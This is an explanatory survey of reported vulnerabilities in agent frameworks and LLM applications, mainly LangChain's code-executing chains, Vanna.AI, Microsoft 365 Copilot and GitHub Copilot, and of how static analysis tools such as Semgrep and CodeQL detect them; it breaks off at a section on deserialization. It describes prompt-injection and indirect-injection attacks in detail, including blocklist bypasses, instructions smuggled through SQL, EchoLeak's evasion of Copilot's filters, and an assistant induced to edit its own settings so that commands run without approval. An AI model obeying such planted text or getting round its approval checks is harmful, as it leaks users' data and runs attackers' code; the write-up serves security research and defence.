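# Vulnerabilities in agent frameworks and language-model applications, and how well code analysis finds them

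## How frameworks turn model text into actions, and how code is checked for flaws

An agent framework is a software library or platform that connects a large language model to tools, data and control flow. A language model by itself only takes in and produces text. The framework is conventional software that sends the model a request, reads the reply, and queries a database, opens a file or starts a program if the reply calls for it. Since 2023, researchers and vendors have published many security flaws in such software, and four products appear repeatedly. LangChain is a library for programmers. LangGraph, from the same developers, is for long-running agents that keep their state between steps. Langflow lets people assemble agents as diagrams in a browser and runs them on a server. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on a user's own machine with access to its shell, files and accounts.

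Static analysis, which examines source code for flaws without running it, is older than agent frameworks and language-model applications. It was developed for programs where the typical mistake lets user input reach a database or a shell unchecked. Agent frameworks contain plenty of such code, but they also call a model whose reply decides what the program does next, a step that the makers of static analysis tools did not have in mind.

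### From a question to an action

*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest arrangement, in which a user types a question on a web page. The framework inserts the question into a prompt template, a fixed text that a developer wrote for one kind of task with a gap for the user's input, and sends the result to the model. The model replies with program code. The framework, not the model, runs the code, and the user sees the output.

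The reply can usually select among several tools. *Anatomy of an LLM RCE* (Reiner, 2024) traced how this works in LoLLMs, an open-source hub for language models that offered its model a calculator. The system prompt (standing instructions for every session) listed the available functions and the format for calling them. A parser searched each reply for blocks in that format and extracted a function name and its parameters. The program looked up the name in a table of functions and called whatever it found there. The calculator then passed the expression from the reply to `eval`, the Python function that evaluates text as code, and the result went back to the model for a final answer. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents call tools offered by separate server programs, the function may run in another process, but the framework still has to turn text into a call.

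Most frameworks also store data as they run, such as the conversation, intermediate results, and documents in a searchable index. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) stresses that agents do not make a single pass from input to output, so text that arrives in one session can shape a tool call in a later one. An older danger is that, to resume work, a framework may have to rebuild program objects from saved data (deserialization). If an attacker can alter that data, rebuilding the objects can itself run code, even when no model is involved.

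### Who might attack

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The obvious attacker is the user, who can type it in. The attack works because models do not separate instructions from other data, according to a Center for Internet Security report summarized in Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026). The model receives the developer's template and the user's question as a single piece of text.

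In indirect injection, an attacker plants instructions in a document, web page or tool result that someone else's agent reads. *RoguePilot Flaw in GitHub Codespaces Enabled Copilot to Leak GITHUB_TOKEN* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an attack, since patched, that began with a GitHub issue, a note people use to report bugs. When a developer opened a cloud workspace from the issue, its description, including hidden instructions, was fed to the Copilot coding assistant as a prompt. Those instructions could make the assistant fetch a proposed code change that the attacker had also prepared, read an internal file through it and leak an access token. *TaintP2X*, by He, Wang and colleagues, classes people who plant text in files as "local" attackers, on the same device or network as the agent. That category is too narrow for this case, because the person who writes an issue can be anywhere.

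A framework that runs as a web service also accepts uploads, settings and requests to run things. If it mishandles any of these, anyone who can reach the server can exploit the mistake without sending the model any text.

### Six lines of Python, checked by hand

The following program simplifies the arrangement that Liu and colleagues describe. `request` holds what a visitor's browser sent, and `model` is a client for a language model that runs on a provider's servers.

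```python
1  question = request.args["q"]
2  template = "Write Python code that answers this: {q}"
3  prompt = template.format(q=question)
4  reply = model.complete(prompt)
5  code = reply.text
6  exec(code)
```

`exec` runs any Python statements it receives, with all the permissions of the program that calls it. A visitor who can steer the model's reply passed to `exec` therefore has remote code execution (RCE), the ability to run code of their choice on someone else's machine over a network.

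Taint analysis tracks whether untrusted data can reach a dangerous operation without passing a check. The place where untrusted data enters is a source, the dangerous operation is a sink, and the check is a sanitizer. Here the source is the web request in line 1, the sink is `exec` in line 6, and there is no sanitizer. The variable `question` is tainted because it comes from the source. The template is a constant, so it is clean, but `prompt` is tainted because it contains `question`.

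The problem starts at line 4. An analyser can track what formatting does to a string, but the code behind `model.complete` only builds a network request and unpacks the response; the computation that relates the two happens on another company's machines. For calls it cannot see into, an analyser needs a summary of how the output depends on the inputs. Xu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the NL/PL Divide*, point out that model calls have no such summaries, and that an analyser without one must either pass all taint along or drop it. If it drops the taint, it treats `reply`, and therefore `code`, as trusted data. It then treats line 6 as no more dangerous than running a constant and reports nothing.

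One fix is to declare the model's output a source, so that taint starts again at line 4. The other is to let taint pass through the call from prompt to reply.

| Line | Value | Reply trusted | Reply declared a source | Taint passes through the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `question` | tainted | tainted | tainted |
| 3 | `prompt` | tainted | tainted | tainted |
| 4 | `reply` | clean | tainted, as a new source | tainted, from `question` |
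| 5 | `code` | clean | tainted | tainted |
| 6 | `exec(code)` | no report | report | report |

Both repairs give the same result on these six lines, but their results differ if the program changes slightly. Suppose line 1 sets a fixed question that the developer wrote. An analyser that declares every reply a source still raises an alarm, although no outsider can influence the reply, while one that passes taint through the call correctly raises none. Now suppose the question is fixed but the provider's model searches the web before it answers. Untrusted text enters on the provider's side, where the analyser cannot track it, so only declaring the reply a source catches the flaw. He and colleagues declare replies as sources but discard cases in which the prompt is hard-coded, which avoids the false alarm in the first example, as the other repair does. In their account, the sinks are the same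 as in conventional software and only the source is new.

How much taint survives the call also depends on the template's wording. Xu and colleagues give three examples that insert the same user text into different templates. A request to translate the text into French keeps its content, a request to rate its sentiment from 1 to 5 reduces it to a digit, and a request for Python code turns it into something executable. In the second example, the reply is a digit only if the model follows the template, and an attacker's text may cause it not to. A line of code that converts the reply to a whole number and fails on anything else does make this case safe, and an analyser can detect that sanitizer.

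When a program is meant to run the model's reply, a suitable sanitizer is hard to find. The standard defence against SQL injection (text that changes the meaning of a database command) is a parameterized query, which treats the user's search term as data whatever it contains. If the model writes the whole command, the program has no separate value to treat as data. LoLLMs tried to restrict its calculator by running `eval` without Python's built-in functions and with only mathematical names available. Reiner bypassed the restriction through the internal structure of Python's objects, and the developers fixed the flaw. An analyser that accepted the restriction as a sanitizer would have missed it.

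### What a warning is worth

A scanner's recall is the share of real flaws that it reports, and its precision is the share of its reports that are real flaws. Trusting every model reply ruins recall, while distrusting every reply can ruin precision. Xu and colleagues measured this on 62 Python files that called a model and contained a dangerous operation. From these they drew 353 pairs, each made up of one value inserted into a prompt and one sink. Three reviewers judged that an attacker who controlled the value could influence what reached the sink in 110 of the pairs. Assuming that taint never passes through the model finds none of the 110. Assuming that it always does finds all of them, a recall of 100%, but also raises 243 false alarms, for a precision of 31.2%.

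The 31.2% figure probably makes the repair look worse than it is. The baseline in that test answered yes to every pair without checking the code after the model call, and in 40 of the 62 files the model's output never reached the dangerous operation. A working taint analyser would trace that output, find no path to the operation in many of those files, and report nothing. It could not determine from the code alone whether a particular prompt lets the attacker's text through.

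The main alternative to reading code is to run it. Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs to trigger faults, and for an agent those inputs can be prompts. If a file that should not exist appears on the disk afterwards, that confirms the path was real. Testing this way requires a working installation of each application, with its keys, databases and services, which He and colleagues name as the chief limit on testing agents at scale.

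### Semgrep and CodeQL

Two widely used static analysers, Semgrep and CodeQL, handle line 4 differently. A Semgrep rule consists of patterns that resemble the code they match. A rule for taint analysis has patterns for sources, sinks and sanitizers, and Semgrep marks every matching expression. According to Semgrep's documentation, taint passes by default through assignments, operators and function calls, from inputs to output. If so, a rule with the web request as source and `exec` as sink would carry taint through the model call with no special treatment, as long as all six lines are in one function.

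In real frameworks they rarely do. Tracking taint between functions requires Semgrep's Pro edition, and tracking it across files works only for some languages. In LoLLMs, the path from reply to `eval` ran through separate functions for generating text, extracting calls and executing them, and the program looked up the last function by name at runtime. Xu and colleagues therefore divide the gap into two layers. An analyser must first treat the reply as tainted. It must then follow the reply through callbacks, framework classes and several files, and fixing line 4 does not help with that.

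Sanitizer rules introduce their own errors. Semgrep's documentation shows a simple rule that treats a variable as safe once the program has passed it to a checking function. In its example, the program then assigns the variable new data from an untrusted source, and the rule misses the flaw.

CodeQL, which belongs to GitHub, first turns code into a database containing the syntax tree, the order in which statements can run, the flow of data and the types of values (Trent, 2026, *Must Learn CodeQL*). Analysts then write queries against that database, and a query can follow a value through several functions and files. CodeQL depends heavily on library models, which are short descriptions of what a library's functions do with data, not language models. Tweag (2025), a software consultancy, used CodeQL to analyze code involving `sarge`, a Python library for running shell commands. CodeQL already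 treated web requests as a source and the system call inside `sarge` as a sink, but Tweag still had to write rules for `sarge` itself. GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 4* suggests how much library models can matter. It describes writing models for Gradio, a Python library for building web interfaces to machine-learning programs, and then finding 11 vulnerabilities in open-source projects that used it.

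Both repairs to the six-line program fit this scheme. GitHub's *Customizing Library Models for Python* documents one kind of entry that adds a taint source and another that adds flow through a function call. Its example of a source is Flask's `request` object, which line 1 reads from, and its example of a sink for code injection is `exec`. The page therefore covers both the source and the sink, and only the step between them is missing. By GitHub's definition, an entry for flow through a call should mean that whoever controls the input has significant control over the output. This is plausible when a prompt asks for Python code but mostly not when it asks for a sentiment score, and a single entry for `model.complete` covers both cases.

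CodeQL groups sources of untrusted data into "threat models" that a user can switch on or off. Only the group for network data is on by default, while local files, database reads and command-line input are optional. With the default settings, CodeQL therefore treats text that a stranger planted in a stored document as trusted when the agent reads it from disk, regardless of what happens at the model call.

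GitHub has begun to cover prompt injection with queries that track text going into a model. GitHub's *CodeQL 2.24.1 improves Maven private registry support and improves query accuracy* (2026) announced an experimental query for Python in February. In July, *CodeQL 2.26.0 (2026-07-08)* (2026) added one for JavaScript and TypeScript that reports user text flowing into a model's system prompt. It also extended the list of prompt sinks for the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google libraries. None of the changes listed in July makes a model's reply a source. A query of this kind covers at most lines 1 to 4. It would raise the same alert for a chatbot that only prints its answer, and it does not report whether the reply reaches `exec`.

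### Three classes of flaw

Liu and colleagues define a vulnerable framework function in a way that shows why the published record needs sorting. Call the function A and the user's input I. A is vulnerable if it involves a model M and contains some operation E that executes code C, where C comes either from the model's reply to the input or from the input itself:

A(I) → ∃E [ E(C) ∧ (C ∈ M(I) ∨ C = I) ]

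The two cases pose very different problems for a code analyser. If C is the input itself, the model plays no part in the path, which is of a kind that analysts have traced in web applications for years. If C comes from M(I), the path runs through line 4.

In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) distinguish flaws by whether an attack depends on the model's output. Ordinary flaws in the software around a model, which they call LLM-ecosystem vulnerabilities, do not need the model to act. Their examples include a path traversal in Open WebUI, where ordinary request data could direct a file operation outside its intended folder, and unsafe deserialization in InvokeAI, where loading an untrusted model file was enough to trigger the flaw. In an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability, the path from attacker to harm passes through a language model's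 output. In Langroid, another agent framework, an attacker could induce the agent to write a malicious expression into one field of a query plan, and the program evaluated that field as code. LangChain's code-executing chains of 2023 had the same kind of flaw. As a rough test, an LLM-in-the-loop flaw stops working if a fixed string replaces the model, while an ordinary flaw still works.

Some harm comes from permitted functions, with no single line of code at fault. *Injeção de prompt*, an article in the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante, describes a case that the company Invariant Labs found in May 2025 in GitHub's official integration for AI assistants. A user asks the assistant to list open issues, one of which was written by a stranger and contains instructions. The assistant follows them, and because its access token also covers the user's private projects, it reads private data and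 passes it on. The user asked it to read the issues, and the token allows it to read private projects and send text. The case involves no `exec` call, and there is no obvious place where a developer could add a missing check.

Ma and colleagues count a model's choice of tool as one form of LLM-in-the-loop flaw, so their category includes some cases of this kind. It helps to separate the two kinds of flaw when judging code analysis, because better taint rules can find the Langroid flaw but will not help much with the GitHub case. A rule that reported every path from untrusted text to a tool that sends data would flag nearly every useful agent. Tracking the data may also fail because, as *Ghost in the Agent* observes, untrusted text can influence which tool the agent uses next without any of it being copied into the call. Vendors have started to sell other methods for finding logic flaws. Help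 Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026) reports that GitHub runs an AI-based scan alongside CodeQL to examine how code behaves and look for flaws in business logic, but the article gives no detection rates.

### What the public record contains

A CVE is the public identifier of one flaw, such as CVE-2024-6982 for the LoLLMs calculator flaw. A CWE is the catalogue number of a type of flaw, such as CWE-94 for code injection or CWE-22 for path traversal. CVSS is a severity score from 0 to 10, and scores of 9.0 or higher are critical. It measures how bad a flaw could be but does not measure whether anyone has exploited it. An advisory is a published notice of a flaw and its fix. Open-source frameworks often use GitHub Security Advisories, which have identifiers beginning with GHSA.

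Ma and colleagues collected such records from the US National Vulnerability Database, GitHub's advisory database and the Open Source Vulnerabilities database. The entries included descriptions, CWEs, severities, affected versions and links to patches. The same flaw can appear in all three databases under different identifiers, so anyone counting flaws has to merge duplicates first.

The CWE is a less reliable guide to the three classes than it looks. Someone reporting the six-line program could reasonably file it under CWE-94 for what happens in line 6, CWE-1426 for failing to validate the output of generative AI, or CWE-1427 for untrusted input in prompts. The security company Mondoo's copy of the CWE-1427 entry mentions remote code execution as a possible result when a model's output feeds a code interpreter. The records also don't reliably show whether an attack needs the model at all,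 so five researchers on Ma and colleagues' team read descriptions, demonstrations, discussions and patches by hand to find out. An advisory is also supposed to list an affected version and a fixed one, which suits a faulty line of code better than an agent that did only what its permissions allowed.

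## Reported flaws in which text given to the model caused the harm

An LLM-in-the-loop flaw is easiest to see in code when the framework passes the model's reply directly to the Python interpreter. Two early LangChain components, known as chains, did this. LLMMathChain answered math questions, and PALChain turned word problems into short programs.

### LLMMathChain

LLMMathChain asked the model to write Python for a calculation and ran the result with `exec`. NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* explains that the design mistakenly relied on the prompt template to confine the model's replies to mathematics. Instead of asking a question, the company's AI Red Team told the model to repeat code that the team supplied, and the chain ran it. The flaw is listed as CVE-2023-29374, with a severity score of 9.8.

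Several people found the flaw independently. A third party reported it on LangChain's public GitHub page on January 30, 2023, and two more reports followed in February. NVIDIA requested a CVE at the end of March because the flaw was severe and LangChain had not yet mitigated it. GitLab's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) is dated April 5. A description of this critical flaw was therefore public for about nine weeks before tools had an advisory to match against installed packages.

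A conventional scan of LangChain in January 2023 would probably have flagged the `exec` call in LLMMathChain. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) gives a short example of agent code with an unsafe `eval` call, which Semgrep and Bandit, a scanner for Python, both detect with their default settings. According to the paper, the two scanners typically miss the example's other risks, which are user text placed in a prompt and a badly configured MCP server. Similarly, a developer would have learned from the LangChain alert that the program runs generated code, but not that a stranger's question could determine what the code does.

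Repairing the chain took several attempts. Include Security, a consultancy, later reviewed the history while auditing an application for the American consumer organization Consumer Reports, which published the findings in *Who's Verifying the Verifier*. One early proposal relied on `eval`, which accepts only a single expression, whereas `exec` accepts a whole program. This stopped some of the attacks in the original bug report, but a single expression can still call a function that starts a system command, and other developers pointed out that the fix was incomplete. *Impact of remote-code execution vulnerability in LangChain* describes another proposal, which would have refused imports and calls to `exec` and `eval` and limited the code's running time. The proposal's author thought this would make attacks much harder but would not eliminate the vulnerability, and wanted a proper sandbox,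 an environment that confines whatever runs inside it.

Developers also discussed containers, WebAssembly (a format for running code in isolation) and a restricted version of Python. Include Security found three such discussions that an automated assistant had closed with nothing resolved.

LangChain had blocked NVIDIA's exploit by version 0.0.141. By version 0.0.245, LLMMathChain was passing the model's expression to `evaluate`, a function in numexpr, a library for fast numerical calculation. According to Miggo's *CVE-2023-39631*, `evaluate` called `eval` on the text without checking it, so an attacker who could steer the model's reply could still run code.

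Both numexpr and LangChain released fixes for CVE-2023-39631. Miggo, a security company, reports that numexpr 2.8.5 added a pattern check that rejects semicolons, colons, opening square brackets and double underscores. Double underscores mark the internal attributes of Python objects, which Reiner used to escape the restricted calculator in LoLLMs. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023) lists LangChain 0.0.308 as patched and describes numexpr as an optional dependency.

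The numexpr version was harder for code analysis to detect than the original, because a rule that looks for `exec` and `eval` would not match the call to `evaluate` in LangChain's code. An analyser would need either numexpr's source code or a library model that lists `evaluate` as a sink for code injection. Listing it as a sink would be correct for numexpr 2.8.4 and debatable for 2.8.5.

LangChain made a similar mistake in October 2023, about a month after the numexpr advisory, when it added LLMSymbolicMathChain for symbolic algebra. This chain passed the model's reply to `sympify`, a function from the SymPy library that also uses `eval`. GitLab's *CVE-2024-46946* (2024) reported the flaw nearly a year later. It cites SymPy's own documentation, so LangChain's developers could probably have learned of the danger there.

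### PALChain and the list of forbidden names

PALChain is named after program-aided language models, which solve problems by writing programs. In *LLM4Shell*, a talk at the Black Hat Asia security conference, Liu and Li say the original version ran the model's code "without any check". They found flaws of this kind with static analysis, searching for dangerous functions and tracing back through the calls that lead to them. GitLab's *CVE-2023-36258* (2023) records the flaw in PALChain and identifies `exec` as the function involved.

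LangChain's fix kept `exec` and put a check in front of it. The check parsed the model's code into a syntax tree, a structure in which every statement and function call is a separate node, and inspected the nodes. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, examined how it worked. In simplified form, with both of its protections switched on, it did this:

```python
1  blocked = {"system", "exec", "execfile", "eval"}
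2  for node in parse(code):
3      if is_import(node):
4          raise ValueError
5      if is_call(node) and called_name(node) in blocked:
6          raise ValueError
7  exec(code)
```

Line 3 is meant to block Python modules that can start other programs, and line 5 is meant to block the best-known ways to run a command. But Python's built-in function `__import__` can load a module when given its name as a string. A call to it passes line 3 because it is not an import statement, and passes line 5 because the function's name is not on the list. Palo Alto Networks used it to run system commands and reported the problem on September 1, 2023. LangChain put a warning on the package's download page the next day and later added more functions to the list. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Multiple Vulnerabilities Affecting LangChain Gen AI* (2024) gives the bypass, CVE-2023-44467, a score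 of 9.8, which rates it at least as severe as a critical flaw in code with no check.

GitLab's *CVE-2024-27444* (2024) describes a bypass of the second fix, the longer list, through eight attributes that the code still allowed. Most of them let a program move from a harmless object to Python's internal classes, and from there to functions that the check was meant to block. The eight include `__import__`, this time as an attribute rather than a function. The check blocked only the names LangChain had listed, so an attacker needed just one dangerous name that was missing from the list.

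A conventional scanner helps little in judging these repairs. The `exec` call stayed in the code throughout, so a simple pattern rule gives the same alert for the original and every repaired version. If an analyst marks the check as a sanitizer, the alert disappears after the first repair, even though two bypasses followed. The code's safety depends on how complete the list is, and that depends on everything Python can do.

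The advisories are also hard to match to the code. OSV's *CVE-2023-36258* (2023) lists 0.0.236 as the version that fixed the original PALChain flaw, but CERT.dk's *ghsa-2qmj-7962-cjq8* (2023), a copy of GitHub's advisory, lists 0.0.247. For the eleven releases in between, the result from a scanner that checks version numbers will depend on its database. GitLab's *CVE-2023-36095* (2023) describes code execution through the same PALChain function and refers to two of the same code changes, so it is probably a second number for the same flaw. Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Execution Affecting langchain package* (2023) credits Lyutoon, the online name of Tong Liu, with finding a PALChain flaw and notes that it is closely related to another entry in Snyk's database.

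| Identifier | Component | What ran the model's text | Versions given for the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-29374 | LLMMathChain | `exec` | LangChain 0.0.141 |
| CVE-2023-36258, CVE-2023-36095 | PALChain | `exec` | LangChain 0.0.236 or 0.0.247 |
| CVE-2023-39631 | LLMMathChain | `eval` inside numexpr | LangChain 0.0.308, numexpr 2.8.5 |
| CVE-2023-44467 | PALChain, after the first check | `exec` | LangChain Experimental 0.0.306 |
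| CVE-2024-27444 | PALChain, after the second check | `exec` | LangChain Experimental 0.0.52 |
| CVE-2024-46946 | LLMSymbolicMathChain | `eval` inside SymPy | affected through LangChain Experimental 0.3.0 |

Two entries in the table look wrong. Palo Alto Networks gives 0.0.306 as the fixed version of LangChain Experimental, but GitLab places the later fix, from February 2024, in version 0.0.52 of that package. The number 0.0.306 probably belongs to the main LangChain package. For the SymPy flaw, GitLab lists affected versions starting at 0.1.17, but in the same advisory it dates the vulnerable chain to October 2023, when LangChain Experimental was still on lower version numbers. If that date is right, some releases before 0.1.17 also contain the flaw, and a version check that uses GitLab's range will miss them.

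### A fix that moved the code

LangChain (2023) announced at the end of July that it had moved every component with a CVE into a separate package, `langchain_experimental`. The company wanted to make the main library more robust while still releasing riskier features quickly. The move was an improvement because installing only the main package no longer included the dangerous chains, but users who followed the migration instructions kept the same code under a new package name.

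Consumer Reports was building a tool to answer plain-English questions about its product ratings, such as which lightweight snowblower scored highest. The tool used LangChain's Pandas DataFrame agent, which has a model write Python to query a table of data. Consultants at Include Security found an existing CVE for this agent, CVE-2023-39659, with advice to upgrade to version 0.0.325 or later. They could not see how such a design could have been fixed, so they read the code.

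The agent passed the model's reply through a function for sanitizing input, then ran every line except the last with `exec` and evaluated the last line with `eval`. The function removed spaces, backticks and the word "python" from around the code, which tidied the formatting but had no effect on security. An analyser that recognized sanitizers by their names would have treated the reply as safe.

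The US National Vulnerability Database and Snyk both listed the problem as solved by an upgrade. The title of the change that the databases cited as the fix said LangChain was deprecating the component, but the change moved it to the experimental package. Include Security ran the published demonstration of the attack against the latest version, and it still worked. Consumer Reports reconsidered whether it needed a Python interpreter and began to try other approaches.

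In this case, reading the source code gave a better answer than checking the advisory. A dependency scanner, which compares installed versions with a database, would have passed an upgraded main package. A simple rule for `exec` would have flagged the experimental package before and after the move. Include Security similarly reports that a quick search of CVE databases turned up nothing on the first page of results, and that the problem became clear only once it had the source.

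### Vanna.AI

Vanna.AI is a Python library that turns questions into SQL, the language of database queries. Researchers at JFrog, a software company, examined it because they expected to find SQL injection. As they report in JFrog's *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024), the more serious flaw was in the feature that draws charts. After it fetched the data, Vanna asked the model to write code for Plotly, a charting library, and ran that code. Charting was on by default. Reduced to its main steps, the program worked like this:

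```python
1  sql = model.complete(sql_prompt(question))
2  data = database.run(sql)
3  code = model.complete(chart_prompt(question, sql, data.columns))
4  exec(code)
```

The user's question reaches line 4 by two routes. It goes directly into the chart prompt, and it also influences the SQL query, which goes into the same prompt. JFrog's researchers first told the model to ignore its instructions, but it replied with ordinary prose, which the database rejected at line 2 as invalid SQL. They then had the model write a valid query that contained their instructions as quoted text. The database accepted the query, line 3 copied it into the chart prompt, and the model followed the instructions when it wrote the chart code.

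The database check therefore filtered the attack text without making it safe, because a valid statement in any language with quoted strings can contain arbitrary text. Vanna also passed the chart code through a function with "sanitize" in its name before `exec`, which did not stop the attack either.

A taint analyser has to track the data through two model calls to follow the second route. An analyser with either repair for the six-line program would still report line 4, because under one repair the reply in line 3 counts as a new source, and under the other the question also enters line 3 directly. If a developer responded by removing the question from the chart prompt, the path through the SQL would remain, but an analyser would find it only if it also treated the first reply as tainted. JFrog says its commercial analyser can now trace prompt injection through the libraries of most major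 model providers, but gives no detection rate.

The flaw has two identifiers because JFrog and Tong Liu found it independently. JFrog's is CVE-2024-5565, and Liu's report through huntr, a platform that pays for vulnerability reports, led to CVE-2024-5826. According to JFrog, the maintainer responded with a guide to hardening installations. This leaves the `exec` call in place and makes each developer who uses the library responsible for confining it. JFrog recommends a sandbox and checks on the model's output, since instructions in a prompt are not a dependable defence.

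### When the reply is a query or a web address

Along with the LLMMathChain flaw, NVIDIA reported two other LangChain flaws that did not involve running Python. SQLDatabaseChain (CVE-2023-32785) had the model write a database query and then ran it. An attacker could make the model write a different query by telling it to ignore its previous instructions. APIChain (CVE-2023-32786) had the model write a web address based on an online service's documentation and then fetched that address. An attacker could substitute a different address. This is server-side request forgery, in which an outsider makes a server send requests for them, possibly to internal systems they cannot reach directly. NVIDIA told LangChain about both flaws in April 2023, and both could still be exploited in version 0.0.193.

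In these chains the dangerous operation is a database call or a web request. Conventional analysers have long treated both as sinks, so they can find the call. But almost every program makes such calls for good reasons, and here the developer wants the model to choose the content. One could argue that LLMMathChain, a calculator, should not have run arbitrary Python, but a component that answers questions about a database has to run queries that nobody wrote in advance.

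Rodrigo Pedro and colleagues studied this problem, which they call prompt-to-SQL injection, in a paper for the 2025 International Conference on Software Engineering. In the applications they examined, a visitor types into a chatbot, a library such as LangChain or LlamaIndex has a model translate the text into SQL, and the model uses the results to answer. They describe several variants of the attack and their effects on application security. The attacker can ask for the harmful query in plain language, and the database receives a well-formed command. Ordinary SQL injection is different because the attacker has to break out of the part of a query that the programmer meant for a value.

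Parameterized queries don't help here, so the practical defence is to limit what the query can do. NVIDIA suggests that each call to an outside service should have no more access than the least privileged person or source that contributed text to the prompt. If an agent has read a stranger's web page, its next database query should run with a stranger's rights. This would also protect against text planted in documents, but the program would have to track where every part of the prompt came from, the same record that taint analysis tries to reconstruct from the code.

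Some SQL chains have also led to code execution. Tenable's *CVE-2024-21513* bases the severity of a flaw in a component called VectorSQLDatabaseChain on the access it gave beyond the database. A legitimate user of the component could already query the database, so an attack gave that user no additional access to the data. But the user could also break out of the application and take files or open connections on the underlying machine.

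### The dispute over whether running code is a flaw

LangChain has always disclosed that some of its components run model-written code. Its July 2023 announcement lists having a model write and execute code among the library's intended uses, along with document retrieval and calls to online services. It also acknowledges that a model may produce something unsafe through its own error or prompt injection. The notice on LangChain's experimental package warns that parts of the code may be dangerous outside a sandbox, and that code without a security notice may still need precautions.

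LangChain's rules for reporting flaws followed from this. An earlier version of its policy distinguished security vulnerabilities from "developer responsibility" and excluded the experimental package from rewards. Reports about that package would be "marked as interesting or waste of time" and published. huntr, which handled reports under those rules, appears to have closed a report about reading and writing files through a SQL agent as merely informative. LangChain's current *security policy* is more practical in tone but keeps the same distinction. It gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete a database table, and advises the developer to restrict the agent's credentials to the tables it needs and consider making them read-only. For other risks, it suggests running the agent in a container.

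The argument for this position is reasonable. Python also runs whatever code it receives, and nobody files a CVE against it for that. If a data analyst uses PALChain in a notebook on her own computer and types every question herself, an attack lets her do nothing she could not already do. NVIDIA accepted part of the argument, stressing that the flaws were in particular chains, which seemed to be included mainly as examples, and not in LangChain's core.

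Liu and Li replied that if a developer puts PALChain behind a public web application, one person types the question and another person's machine runs the code. They tested 51 applications and found 17 vulnerable. They also doubted that developers had good ways to protect themselves at the time. They considered home-made sandboxes and instructions in the prompt inadequate, and thought that starting a container for each request took too long.

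The severity scores implicitly reflect the researchers' position. Wiz's *CVE-2023-29374* shows that the LLMMathChain flaw was scored 9.8 on the assumption that someone could attack over a network without an account or any help from a user. That assumption fits a public chatbot well, but the same code would deserve a far lower score, or none, for the analyst running it in her notebook. A scanner cannot distinguish the two cases by reading LangChain's source, because the difference is in how somebody else deploys the library.

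The later bypasses of PALChain's restrictions count as flaws even if the original design was a legitimate feature. LangChain had added settings called `allow_imports` and `allow_command_exec`, and a developer who switched both off had reason to believe that the model's code could not import modules or run commands. The bypasses made that belief false, wherever the chain was running. A bypass of the calculator in LoLLMs also counts as a flaw, because its restricted `eval` showed that its developers meant to allow only arithmetic.

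Indirect injection is also a problem for LangChain's position. The analyst's own prompts in the notebook pose no threat to her, but if her agent also reads web pages or shared files, someone else can write part of its prompt. LangChain's advice to restrict permissions is still sound, and several of the researchers give it too. The disagreement is over who should have to act on it. If a library runs code unrestricted by default, thousands of developers have to add the restrictions themselves, and some won't know they need to.

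Reward rules also affect which code analysis findings enter the public record. On its *Responsible Disclosure* page, LangChain asks for a demonstrated effect and generally excludes theoretical issues. Intigriti, another platform for such reports, excludes those generated mainly by AI or automated tools unless a person has validated them and built a working demonstration. These rules spare maintainers many false alarms, but they also mean that an accurate scanner alert about an `exec` call does not count as a vulnerability until someone has made the model produce the attack.

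### Harm through ordinary functions

Some attacks need neither an interpreter nor a database. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using the user's email and documents. In June 2025, Microsoft and the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Copilot that Aim's researchers had found. An attacker could exploit it by emailing the victim instructions worded as if for a human reader. The email would have no effect until the victim asked Copilot about a related subject. Copilot would then search the mailbox, find the email, and place it in the prompt alongside internal documents.

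The instructions led the model to put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. When the victim's browser displayed the answer, it tried to load the image and so sent the details out, without the victim clicking anything. Microsoft had defences against this, but Aim found a way past each. The email was worded to avoid the filter for injected instructions. The step that removed outside links from answers did not remove links written in a less common way. The page could load images only from a list of permitted sites, but the list included Microsoft services that could pass a request on to an outside address. Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

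No single line in such a system is comparable to `exec(code)`. Searching a mailbox and displaying an answer are the whole purpose of the product. Outsiders could not have scanned Copilot's source code, and Aim's researchers worked by probing the running service. Microsoft's own analysts could in principle have traced email text to the code that displays images, since web developers have long known that untrusted text on a page can leak data. But every answer Copilot gives takes that path, so it would have been more useful for an analyser to check whether the link removal covered every way of writing a link. This is similar to the question about PALChain's list of names.

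Security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that instructions hidden in a project's files could make GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant running in the Visual Studio Code editor, change the editor's settings file for that project. Changing one setting let Copilot run commands on the developer's machine without asking for approval. Microsoft patched the flaw, CVE-2025-53773, in August 2025.

The vulnerable operation was writing a file, which coding assistants do routinely. This write was dangerous only because the file controlled the assistant's own permissions. A static rule could catch it if somebody had first listed the settings file as sensitive and required approval for any change to it. Without that listing, the write looks like any other edit. The command that finally runs is a conventional sink, but by then the program has already used a supported setting to remove the approval step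 that should have protected it.

The RoguePilot attack of 2026, which began with hidden text in a GitHub issue, has the same structure. A developer might have asked for any of the steps the assistant took, but the attack depended on the order of the steps and on who had written the instructions.

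## Reported flaws in how LangChain and LangGraph store, load and fetch data

An agent that waits for a person to approve a step, or resumes a conversation the next day, needs a record of what it has done. LangChain and LangGraph contain a lot of code that saves and loads such records and fetches files and web pages. LangChain's 2023 flaws were mostly in components that ran a model's reply as code. Eight CVEs published between December 2025 and May 2026 are in the code that stores, loads and fetches data, and an attacker can exploit most of them without making a model do anything.

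### Why loading saved data can run code

To save an object, a program has to turn it into text or bytes (serialization). JSON, a common text format, can hold only simple values such as text and numbers, and lists and dictionaries (sets of named fields) made from them, so loading plain JSON can't run code.

An agent's state also includes messages, prompt templates and connections to model providers, which are objects of particular classes. A framework can save such an object by recording its class name and the values needed to build it. To load the object, the framework looks up the class and builds it from those values. If attackers can write the saved record, they choose the class and the values.

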